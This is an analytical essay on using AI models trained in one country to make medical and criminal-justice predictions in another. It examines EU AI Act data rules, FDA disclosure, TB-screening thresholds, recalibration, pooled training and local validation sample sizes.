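The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. According to its preamble, the reasons were late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. More than 110 businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause for similar reasons, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

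| Systems | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned crime prediction | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Reoffending tools and other Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole product line, so a company that has sold one copy by that date can keep selling identical copies. The Dutch probation services used OxRec about 44,000 times a year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Even if OxRec counts as AI, an unchanged version in use before December 2027 would not have to meet Article 10 until August 2030.

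Medical devices may leave the AI Act's high-risk regime before its rules apply to them. Health Action International, a campaign group, opposed an amendment in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that would have kept such devices "high-risk" in name but removed the main duties. The amendment failed. MedTech Europe, an industry body that wanted device law to be the only route to compliance, regretted this in *AI Act deal lands* (2026). But the Commission had already proposed a similar change in its reform of device law, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Under that change, the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices, according to Osborne Clarke, another law firm. The TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of technical inspection bodies, was still warning against the change at the end of September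 2026 in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026).

The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product laws protect people at least as well as the Act does. The Commission can then limit the Act's duties, including those in Article 10, for products covered by those laws.

### A tool trained in the US and sold in Portugal

Imagine that an American company has trained a model to predict sepsis on emergency visits in California and Massachusetts, and wants to start selling it to Portuguese hospitals in 2029. The Act applies even though the company is American, because Article 2 covers providers "established or located within the Union or in a third country", as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. Assuming the present dates hold and medical devices stay in the regime, the company would have to give a notified body documents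 that show:

- which patients and hospital departments the model is for
- where the records came from, and how the American hospitals defined sepsis and measured each predictor
- which differences between the American and Portuguese settings could affect the predictions
- what is missing from the data, and what the company has done about it.

With American data alone, the company could not use the presumption in Article 42(1). A test on Portuguese patients would be strong evidence but apparently would not qualify, because the article requires both training and testing on data from the setting. The company would have to argue that its data as a whole take enough account of Portugal.

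Article 10 does not define how much data from each country is enough. Suppose a model detects 85% of sepsis cases in the US but only 65% in Portugal, and the company tests it on 10,000 American cases and 100 Portuguese ones. The combined sensitivity is (8,500 + 65) / 10,100, or 84.8%, which hides the poor performance in Portugal. Article 10 lets providers combine datasets and does not clearly oblige them to report each country's result separately, though a careful notified body would ask for the separate figures anyway.

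The Act does not set a sample size either. If 5% of emergency patients have sepsis, the usual minimum of 100 cases requires records of about 2,000 visits. One large Lisbon hospital could supply these, but its patients may not resemble those of a rural hospital in the Alentejo. The company might also describe its market as "hospitals in the EU" and offer German data. The Act does not specify whether the "geographical setting" would then be Portugal or the whole Union.

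An assessor could compare the make-up of the two populations, such as their ages and diseases, or the model's results in each. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions. The Tajik prisoners had nearly the same base rate of violent reoffending as the Swedish ones, but OxRec greatly underestimated their risk. Conversely, ancestry differs greatly between London's ethnic groups but hardly affected the accuracy of retinal screening there. Results are therefore the better measure, and the make-up of the population is useful mainly for deciding where to look for errors. Technical standards could specify what to measure, but their delay was a main reason for postponing the rules.

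If the company instead sold Portugal's prison service a tool that predicts reoffending, it would check its own compliance, because among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can need assessment by a notified body. But the data would be harder to judge than in the sepsis example, since an American dataset may record arrests while a Portuguese one records convictions.

The exemption for existing products could also discourage companies from fixing their models. If the company had sold its first copy in Portugal before August 2028, it could keep selling the American model unchanged. Retraining the model on data from Portuguese patients might count as a significant design change and subject the company to all the high-risk duties at once.

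### Foreign data in US device approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long allowed companies to base an application for premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices, entirely on foreign clinical data if three conditions hold. The data must be "applicable to the U.S. population and U.S. medical practice", competent investigators must have done the studies, and the FDA must be able to verify the data, by inspection if necessary.

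The mention of medical practice is useful because some models depend on what doctors do as well as on who the patients are. The Ugandan triage model, for example, predicted admission, which is a doctor's decision. But the rule covers the evidence that a device is safe and effective, not the records used to train it. If a model were trained entirely on Indian records and tested in Ohio, Article 10 would require the provider to account for the Indian records, but this rule would not.

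Most AI devices also avoid premarket approval by taking a lighter route, known as 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In January 2025, the FDA published non-binding draft guidance for AI devices on all routes. It recommends that companies describe how they collected their training and test data and explain how well the data represent the device's intended patients. It also suggests that they publish a short summary of the model.

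The FDA has no role in criminal justice. Since 2018, federal law has required the Department of Justice to validate the risk tool for federal prisoners every year and publish the results. This duty is clearer than anything in Article 10. But most American prisoners are in state prisons or local jails, which the law does not cover.

### What device makers disclose

Hospitals abroad that want to know where an American device's data came from usually look at the public summary of the FDA's decision. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covers the summaries for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023.

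| Information in the public documents | Share of devices |
|---|---|
| Detailed results of performance studies | 46.1% |
| Age of the people studied | 18.4% |
| Race or ethnicity | 3.6% |
| Link to a scientific publication on safety and effectiveness | 1.9% |
| Socioeconomic data | 0.9% |

None of these figures is the share of devices whose makers disclose which country the data came from. Rana, Bhagat and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty*, write that fewer than 4% of devices report "geographic or racial diversity", but the figure they cite covers only race and ethnicity. An earlier review, *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu and colleagues, 2021), comes closer to measuring geographic disclosure. Of 130 devices, only 41 had public documents that gave the number of sites where the company had tested them, and 12 of those 41 were tested at one or two sites.

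The FDA may have seen information that is missing from a public summary, because companies submit far more than the agency publishes. But a hospital in Accra or La Paz cannot compare its own patients with the training population without knowing who was in it. The European rules may not help, because the technical documentation they require goes to authorities and notified bodies, not to the public.

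### Reliance on another country's approval

Many countries lack the staff to assess every device, so they give weight to other regulators' decisions, a practice called reliance. Malaysia, for instance, shortens its review for devices already approved in places such as the EU, the US and Japan. The Thai clinics that tried Google's eye-screening model relied on its European clearance.

Reliance works well for questions with the same answer everywhere, such as whether the software is secure or the company controls its versions properly, but accuracy can vary between countries. A European assessor who applies Article 10 will ask whether the data suit the European setting for which the provider intends the device. If a ministry in West Africa then accepts the certificate, nobody has checked whether the data suit West African patients, although the assessor has made no mistake and the certificate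 may be correct for Portugal.

The World Health Organization (WHO) encourages regulatory authorities to rely on one another's work, but holds that each remains responsible for its own decisions. Its 2023 publication *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* recommends that developers document the size, setting and make-up of their training data. It also recommends external validation on data that represent the population and setting where the system will be used. This guidance is more specific about testing than Article 10, but the WHO cannot enforce it.

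In its 2018 guideline on foreign trial data for medical devices, China, an upper-middle-income country, tells companies to consider differences in patients and clinical conditions and to show that these do not undermine the results for China. Companies will do that work to enter such a large market, but a small country that made the same demand might get no applications.

### The risk of keeping useful tools out

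The main objection to local-data duties is that a local study costs about the same however many customers a company has. If a study costs €100,000, a company with 500 hospital customers in a large country spends €200 per hospital. In a country with 20 such hospitals, it spends €5,000 per hospital and may decide not to do the study. Patients there then lose a tool that might have helped them. In the Tanzanian trial of eye screening, almost twice as many people with referable disease reached a specialist in the AI group as in the other group, although the systems tested in Tanzania had been developed elsewhere.

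The objection is strong against a duty to train on local data but weaker against a duty to test. The Singapore eye model was trained on no Zambian images and still found almost all the severe cases in Zambia. But the Oxford COVID-19 model performed close to chance in Hanoi, and a hospital that bought it unchecked would have paid for a tool that could send infected patients to a clean ward. Without a test, a regulator cannot tell whether a model will work in a new country.

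Small countries can also reduce the cost by paying for the test data once instead of having each company collect its own. Rana and colleagues describe an English scheme that released the last stage of its funding only when an algorithm met accuracy and fairness targets on held-back images from a national COVID-19 collection. They also cite a project in which outside evaluators audited eye-screening algorithms without exposing patients' records. They want poorer countries to appoint national institutions to run such tests and to make the results a condition of public purchasing. This approach does not help where hospitals keep no usable records, and someone still has to pay to maintain the test data. But a ministry could accept a foreign certificate for everything except accuracy, and ask for one accuracy result measured on a few hundred to a few thousand of its own patients, depending on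 how common the disease is.

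## Adjusting, rebuilding or pooling where local data are scarce

If a ministry tests a foreign model on its own patients and finds that it works badly, the ministry can adjust the model by setting a new threshold or correcting the predicted risks with national statistics. It can also replace the model with one trained jointly with other countries or built at home.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it has achieved | Main weakness |
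|---|---|---|---|
| Local threshold | A few hundred local scores, plus confirmed diagnoses to count missed cases | Tuberculosis software that meets or nearly meets the WHO's accuracy target in most countries tested | Cannot improve the ranking |
| Recalibration from national statistics | Disease rates and average risk factors by age and sex | Heart and stroke risk charts for 21 world regions | Errors in the statistics carry over into the predictions |
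| Pooled training | Individual records from every partner, with the same predictors | Good results for epilepsy in Africa, mixed results elsewhere | The largest partner can dominate |
| Local model | Usually hundreds or thousands of local records | Higher accuracy than unchanged imports in Florida, Kentucky and five African sites | Small datasets and few outside tests |

### Tuberculosis software and local thresholds

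Tuberculosis screening programmes often X-ray people's chests and then test the sputum (coughed-up phlegm) of anyone whose X-ray looks suspicious. Testing everyone is expensive because the usual test, Xpert, needs a cartridge that costs about $8. Many places lack radiologists to read the X-rays, but software can read them instead. It gives each X-ray a score from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1, and the programme tests everyone who scores above a threshold.

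The WHO has recommended software for the computer-aided detection of TB since 2021 for people aged 15 and over. It reviewed three products at the time and approved six in June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). In its guideline, the WHO reports that accuracy varied substantially between settings even with the same product and threshold. It therefore considers calibrating the threshold for each setting and population essential.

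The variation is clear in data from Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2024), *Expanding molecular diagnostic coverage for tuberculosis by combining computer-aided chest radiography*. They collected Xpert results by score from four countries, three of which used the same version of qXR, made by the Indian company Qure.ai. The table uses their counts to calculate how a threshold of 0.3 would have performed in two of those countries.

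| | Bangladesh | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| People tested with Xpert | 24,079 | 1,021 |
| Share with tuberculosis | 15.3% | 8.3% |
| Sensitivity at 0.3 | 96% | 95% |
| Specificity at 0.3 | 61% | 30% |
| Share of flagged people with tuberculosis | 31% | 11% |
| Share with tuberculosis among scores of 0.9 or more | 70% | 29% |

The threshold would have found nearly all the tuberculosis cases in both countries. But among people without tuberculosis, it would have flagged 70% of the Nigerians, compared with 39% of the Bangladeshis.

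The lower base rate in Nigeria explains only part of the gap at the highest scores. If a score of 0.9 had been as strong a sign of tuberculosis there as in Bangladesh, about 54% of the Nigerians with that score would have had the disease, but only 29% did. The observed share was also low in Viet Nam, at 31%, with five times as many tests as in Nigeria.

Case mix probably accounts for much of the rest. The Bangladeshis had symptoms and sought care in Dhaka, while mobile teams in Nigeria went to nomads and remote villages. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that screening people who have not sought care tends to find earlier disease, which can look different on an X-ray. The specificities also apply only to people who had an Xpert test. Programmes chose these people for their symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, so the data exclude many people with clear lungs.

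*A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven products on 3,901 adults with a cough in seven low- and middle-income countries. Three products met the WHO's target of at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity across the whole group, but results differed by country. In a preliminary analysis, the product CAD4TB had a sensitivity of 93% in South Africa but 80% in Tanzania at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to detect 90% of the Tanzanian cases cut specificity there to 48%.

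Local thresholds improved the results for most countries, but not for people with HIV, people aged 50 or over, or people who had had tuberculosis before. A threshold cannot separate people whose X-rays look alike. HIV can make tuberculosis hard to see on an X-ray, and scars from an earlier infection can look like a new one.

### Setting a threshold in Manila

To measure sensitivity properly, a programme has to test people with low scores too, which costs money and finds few cases. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that the charity Médecins Sans Frontières used in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila.

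The team ran the stored X-rays of 641 people through CAD4TB. Radiologists had sent 224 of them (35%) for testing, and the 224th-highest score was 27, so at a threshold of 27 the software would have referred the same number. The team started slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases. But the laboratory could test only about 30 of the 87 people screened on a busy day, and within two weeks the software was referring more than that. The team raised the threshold to 28 and, eight months later, to 32.

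After the last change, the share of people referred for their score fell from 33% to 25%, and the share of those tests that were positive rose from 15.2% to 17.4%. The programme also found fewer cases per person screened (4.2%, down from 4.9%). It may have missed more people with tuberculosis, or fewer of the people screened may have had it. The programme couldn't tell which, because it tested people with low scores only if they had symptoms. *Beyond overall accuracy* describes another Philippine project, in which raising the qXR threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the estimated share of tests saved from 25% to 42%, and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10%.

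A programme may also have to repeat this work after a software update. According to preliminary figures from the Stop TB Partnership, an international alliance, a CAD4TB threshold score of 50 gave a sensitivity of 97% in version 6 and 90% in version 7. Version 7 was better overall, but a programme that kept the threshold at 50 after updating would have missed more than three times as many cases. The Partnership notes in its guide to choosing a threshold that only the manufacturer can change the setting in the software.

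Manufacturers do not seem to publish how much of their training data came from low- and middle-income countries. *Optimising computer aided detection to identify intra-thoracic tuberculosis on chest x-ray*, a study that fine-tuned software for South African children, cites this lack of openness about training as a reason to doubt reported results. *A systematic review of the diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-based computer programs* lists the image collections that developers of early programs used for training and testing. They include images from Shenzhen and New Delhi as well as from South Korea, Japan and the United States. Middle-income countries have therefore contributed images from early on, which may be one reason the software transfers fairly well between them.

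### Risk charts corrected with national statistics

A threshold determines whom to flag, but doctors need accurate percentages to tell patients their actual risk. Few poorer countries have followed enough people for long enough to measure these percentages. The WHO's cardiovascular risk charts, revised in 2019, therefore use statistics on whole populations to estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, with a separate chart for each of 21 world regions.

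The developers worked in four steps:

1. They estimated the weights of age, smoking, blood pressure, diabetes and cholesterol from 85 long-term studies of about 376,000 people.
2. For each region, sex and age group, they took the average level of each risk factor from health surveys and calculated the risk that the model predicted at those levels.
3. They compared this prediction with the estimated rate of heart attacks and strokes in the same group.
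4. They adjusted the baseline and the spread of the predictions until the two agreed as closely as possible across age groups.

Suppose the model predicts a risk of 8% for the average man of 60 in some region, but the statistics show 16%. If only the baseline needs correcting, the underlying rate of heart attacks and strokes has to be multiplied by about 2.1. This raises a predicted risk of 5% to 10%, and one of 15% to 29%.

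The corrections make a large difference. For a 60-year-old man who smokes, has no diabetes, and has a systolic blood pressure of 140 and a total cholesterol of 5 millimoles per litre, the ten-year risk is 11% on the chart for Andean Latin America and 30% on the chart for Central Asia. A doctor who gives preventive drugs to everyone above 20% would treat him in Kazakhstan but not in Peru.

In the second step, the developers compared the local rate with the rate the model predicted for local people. Comparing it with the rate in the original studies instead would have caused a mistake with OxRec in Tajikistan. A prison service could compare predicted and actual rates using a survey of its prisoners and a national reoffending rate, without following anyone individually. But most countries with large prison populations have not published a national reoffending rate.

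The method assumes that each risk factor has the same relative effect everywhere. Its percentages also depend on the accuracy of the disease statistics, which are themselves estimates from models in countries without reliable death registers. In 19 further groups of people, the charts' models had AUCs of about 0.69 to 0.83. This supports the models' ranking of people by risk, but it does not show that the percentages are right in regions where nobody has followed patients.

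### Pooled training in England and Vietnam

Yang and colleagues combined records from four English hospital groups and the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City to train AI to recognise COVID-19. The Vietnamese hospital supplied 1,092 of the 42,385 training records (2.6%), while Portsmouth, one of the English groups, supplied more than half.

A model fitted to pooled records favours the partner with more patients because fitting reduces the average error over all patients. Suppose a change in the weights reduces the error by 0.01 for each English patient and increases it by 0.3 for each Vietnamese patient. If English patients far outnumber Vietnamese ones, the average error can still fall by about 0.002, so fitting keeps the change.

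The imbalance was even greater among patients without COVID-19. Because three-quarters of the Vietnamese patients had the disease, they made up about 28% of the COVID-19 cases in the training data but only 0.7% of the patients without it. The model therefore learned to recognise patients without COVID-19 almost entirely from English emergency department data.

Yang and colleagues tried two ways of correcting this. In adversarial training, a second network predicts which hospital a patient came from, and the main model is trained to make that prediction harder. The reward-based method gives the model points for correct predictions, weighted to even out errors between hospitals. The researchers also tried leaving out the predictors that differed most between the countries.

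| Model trained on the pooled data | AUC, English hospitals | AUC, Ho Chi Minh City | Specificity, Ho Chi Minh City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, no correction | 0.85–0.90 | 0.72 | 17% |
| Without temperature | 0.85–0.91 | 0.77 | 22% |
| Without respiratory rate | 0.83–0.89 | 0.69 | 21% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83–0.85 | 0.76 | 23% |
| Reward-based method | 0.84–0.89 | 0.78 | 24% |
| XGBoost, no correction | 0.86–0.91 | 0.84 | 16% |

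The reward-based method raised the Vietnamese AUC by 0.06 with little loss of performance at the English hospitals. But replacing the neural network with XGBoost raised it by 0.11 without any correction for imbalance, so the choice of model mattered more than the correction. The gain in specificity was also small in practice. The reward-based method correctly ruled out COVID-19 in about six more patients than the uncorrected network did, out of only about 92 patients in the Vietnamese test group who didn't have the disease.

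A local threshold might have helped more. The researchers used one threshold for all the hospitals and set it on data that were 99% English. At that threshold, XGBoost found 98.9% of the Vietnamese cases, well above the 90% target, so the hospital could have raised the threshold and cleared more patients. The researchers also did not test a model trained only on the Vietnamese records, so it is unclear whether the English ones helped the hospital.

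Pooling can fail even when the datasets are similar in size. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Malignancy Prediction of Small Lung Nodules in Different Populations*, trained neural networks to tell which small lung lumps were cancerous, using scans of 669 lumps from Taiwan and 600 from the United States. The AUCs below are approximations calculated from the percentage changes and ranges in the paper.

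| Training data | Tested in Taiwan | Tested in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Local scans only | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| The other country's scans only | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Both countries' scans together | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| The other country's scans, then fine-tuning on local ones | 0.97 | 0.90 |

One likely reason is that hazy lumps, known as ground-glass nodules, were cancerous in 64% of the Taiwanese cases but 25% of the American ones. Chen, Hou and colleagues recommend fine-tuning, which did far better than pooling but no better than training on the local scans alone. Both countries are also rich, and each had several hundred scans. As in the Vietnamese hospitals, the benefit of starting from a foreign model is uncertain once a hospital has enough records to train its own.

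### Local building in India and Colombia

India has started by building datasets instead of models. Medical Imaging Datasets for India (MIDAS) is a joint programme of the Indian Council of Medical Research, the Indian Institute of Science and the technology centre ARTPARK. According to Rana and colleagues, the programme scores each dataset from 0 to 100 on how well it represents patients and on its documentation, technical quality and governance. The scores correspond to grades from bronze to diamond, and outsiders audit each dataset before release.

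The first gold-graded collection, released in October 2024, contains 1,000 images of mouth lesions from six cancer centres. Users downloaded it 738 times within a month of its appearing on India's national AI platform. A collection on lesions of the dura, the membrane around the brain, followed in March 2025.

These releases show that Indian institutions can collect, grade and share images along with patients' age, gender and ethnicity. Rana and colleagues, most of whom work for the institutions behind MIDAS, also claim that the releases show robust, generalisable models are feasible, but they report no results from any model trained on the images. A fair test would be to train one model on the mouth images and another on foreign ones, then run both at an Indian hospital that supplied neither set.

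*HUCSR-Net* (Velandia and Florez, 2026) describes a model built to detect blood clots in the lungs on scans from one hospital in Bogotá, Colombia. The dataset's 128,484 images come from only 86 patients, half of whom had a clot. The best AUC was 0.70, with a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 27%, so the model would wrongly flag nearly three-quarters of the scans without a clot.

Even these figures are probably too high, because they come from the best of several experiments and were measured on the same patients that the researchers used to decide when to stop training. Velandia and Florez call the model comparable to models built on thousands of patients, although they cite AUCs above 0.90 for those models. They also write that more than 85% of its negative results were correct, but their table implies about 73%.

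The project shows that a hospital can train such a network on a single workstation. It had enough computing power but too few patients. A better first step would have been to run an existing clot detector on data from the same 86 patients, which might have shown whether the hospital needed a new model.

### How many people a local test needs

Under newer guidance led by the statistician Richard Riley, researchers calculate the sample size instead of using the fixed minimum of 100 people with the outcome and 100 without. They decide how precisely they need to estimate the model's calibration, its AUC and its usefulness at the chosen threshold, then work out the sample each estimate requires and take the largest.

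The simplest of these calculations concerns the ratio of actual to predicted outcomes. For a base rate b and a number of outcomes E, the 95% confidence interval runs from the measured ratio divided by k to the measured ratio multiplied by k, where approximately

k = e^(1.96 × √((1 − b) / E))

With 100 outcomes and a base rate of 15%, k is 1.2, so the true ratio could be about 20% higher than the measured one. Reducing that margin to 10% takes about 360 outcomes. The table shows this calculation for two imaginary services.

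| | Small prison service | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People per year | 300 released | 2,500 patients |
| Share with the outcome | 15% | 2% |
| People needed for 100 outcomes | 667 (2.2 years) | 5,000 (2 years) |
| People needed for 10% precision | 2,400 (8 years) | 20,700 (8.3 years) |

The prison service also has to wait a year or more after the last release to see who reoffends. Over eight years, the law, policing and the prisoners may change, so the result could be out of date by the time it is precise enough to use.

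A much smaller test can still catch a large error. With only 20 reoffenders, k is about 1.5. That would have been enough to expose the problem in Tajikistan, where the original OxRec formula predicted about a fifth of the violent reoffences that occurred, and the test would have needed only about 135 released prisoners. Small services can therefore check for large errors, even if they can't measure small ones or test each group of prisoners separately.

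### Updating, repeated testing or local ownership

Supporters of updating argue that it saves both time and data. Building OxRec required records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners, while the Tajik researchers updated it with 970. A small country that insisted on its own tool might wait many years for one, and could end up with something like the Colombian model. Updating also preserves sound findings from the larger dataset, such as the link between earlier and later violence.

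The evidence supports adjusting an existing model where it still ranks local people well, as OxRec and the Ugandan triage model did. Where the ranking fails, as with the Oxford COVID-19 model in Hanoi, little of the model is worth keeping. Researchers also have less experience with borrowing models than the number of papers suggests. In the review by Li and colleagues, only two of the 86 studies that transferred a model to new data had taken it from an outside source. In the other 84, the researchers had trained the original model themselves, which a small hospital could rarely do. Fifteen of the 86 never compared the result with a model built without borrowing.

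Li and colleagues also describe a growing argument that researchers should prioritise repeated local validation over external validation. Good results from elsewhere come from different patients at another time, and even good local results can become outdated. The change of CAD4TB version altered what a given score meant, and a software fault in Dutch probation offices went unnoticed until an inspection. Regular checks at each site could catch both kinds of problem.

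The objection to repeated local testing is that most sites are too small. A clinic that tested its model on 50 cases every year would see the results vary by chance, and might change a model that was working. In the American survey data on suicide attempts, re-estimating all the weights on 250 records made the score worse. Repeated testing is more realistic if sites use the same definitions and a national body combines their results. Each site would also watch for sudden changes in how many people the model flags. Such changes show up within weeks, as in Manila, and sites can detect them without following people up to learn their outcomes.

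Beyond testing, Rana and colleagues want institutions close to the patients to control how others collect, use and profit from the data, and to decide how to judge the models. Otherwise, they argue, foreign companies choose which diseases to work on and what counts as good performance, and a country can only accept or refuse the product. The tuberculosis programmes lend this argument some support, because a programme that has measured the right threshold for its own population still has to ask the manufacturer to enter it.

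But ownership does not make a model accurate. Malaysia's courts use software from a Malaysian state-owned company, and nobody has published a test of it. Rana and colleagues' most striking evidence that foreign models do harm is wrong. They write that chest X-ray models from the United States and Europe lose up to 25 percentage points of AUC in African populations, but they cite the joint-training study by Yang and colleagues, which used blood tests and vital signs from England and Vietnam and included no X-rays or African patients.

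On this evidence, a country with few records should usually start by testing an existing tool and updating it if it ranks people well. Building a new tool is better when no imported tool ranks local people well, or when none exists for a locally important disease. The test data are the most important thing to control locally, because a ministry that holds them can check any supplier's model, including one built at home. The purchase contract can also allow the ministry to change the threshold itself and require the supplier to announce each new version in time for a fresh test.
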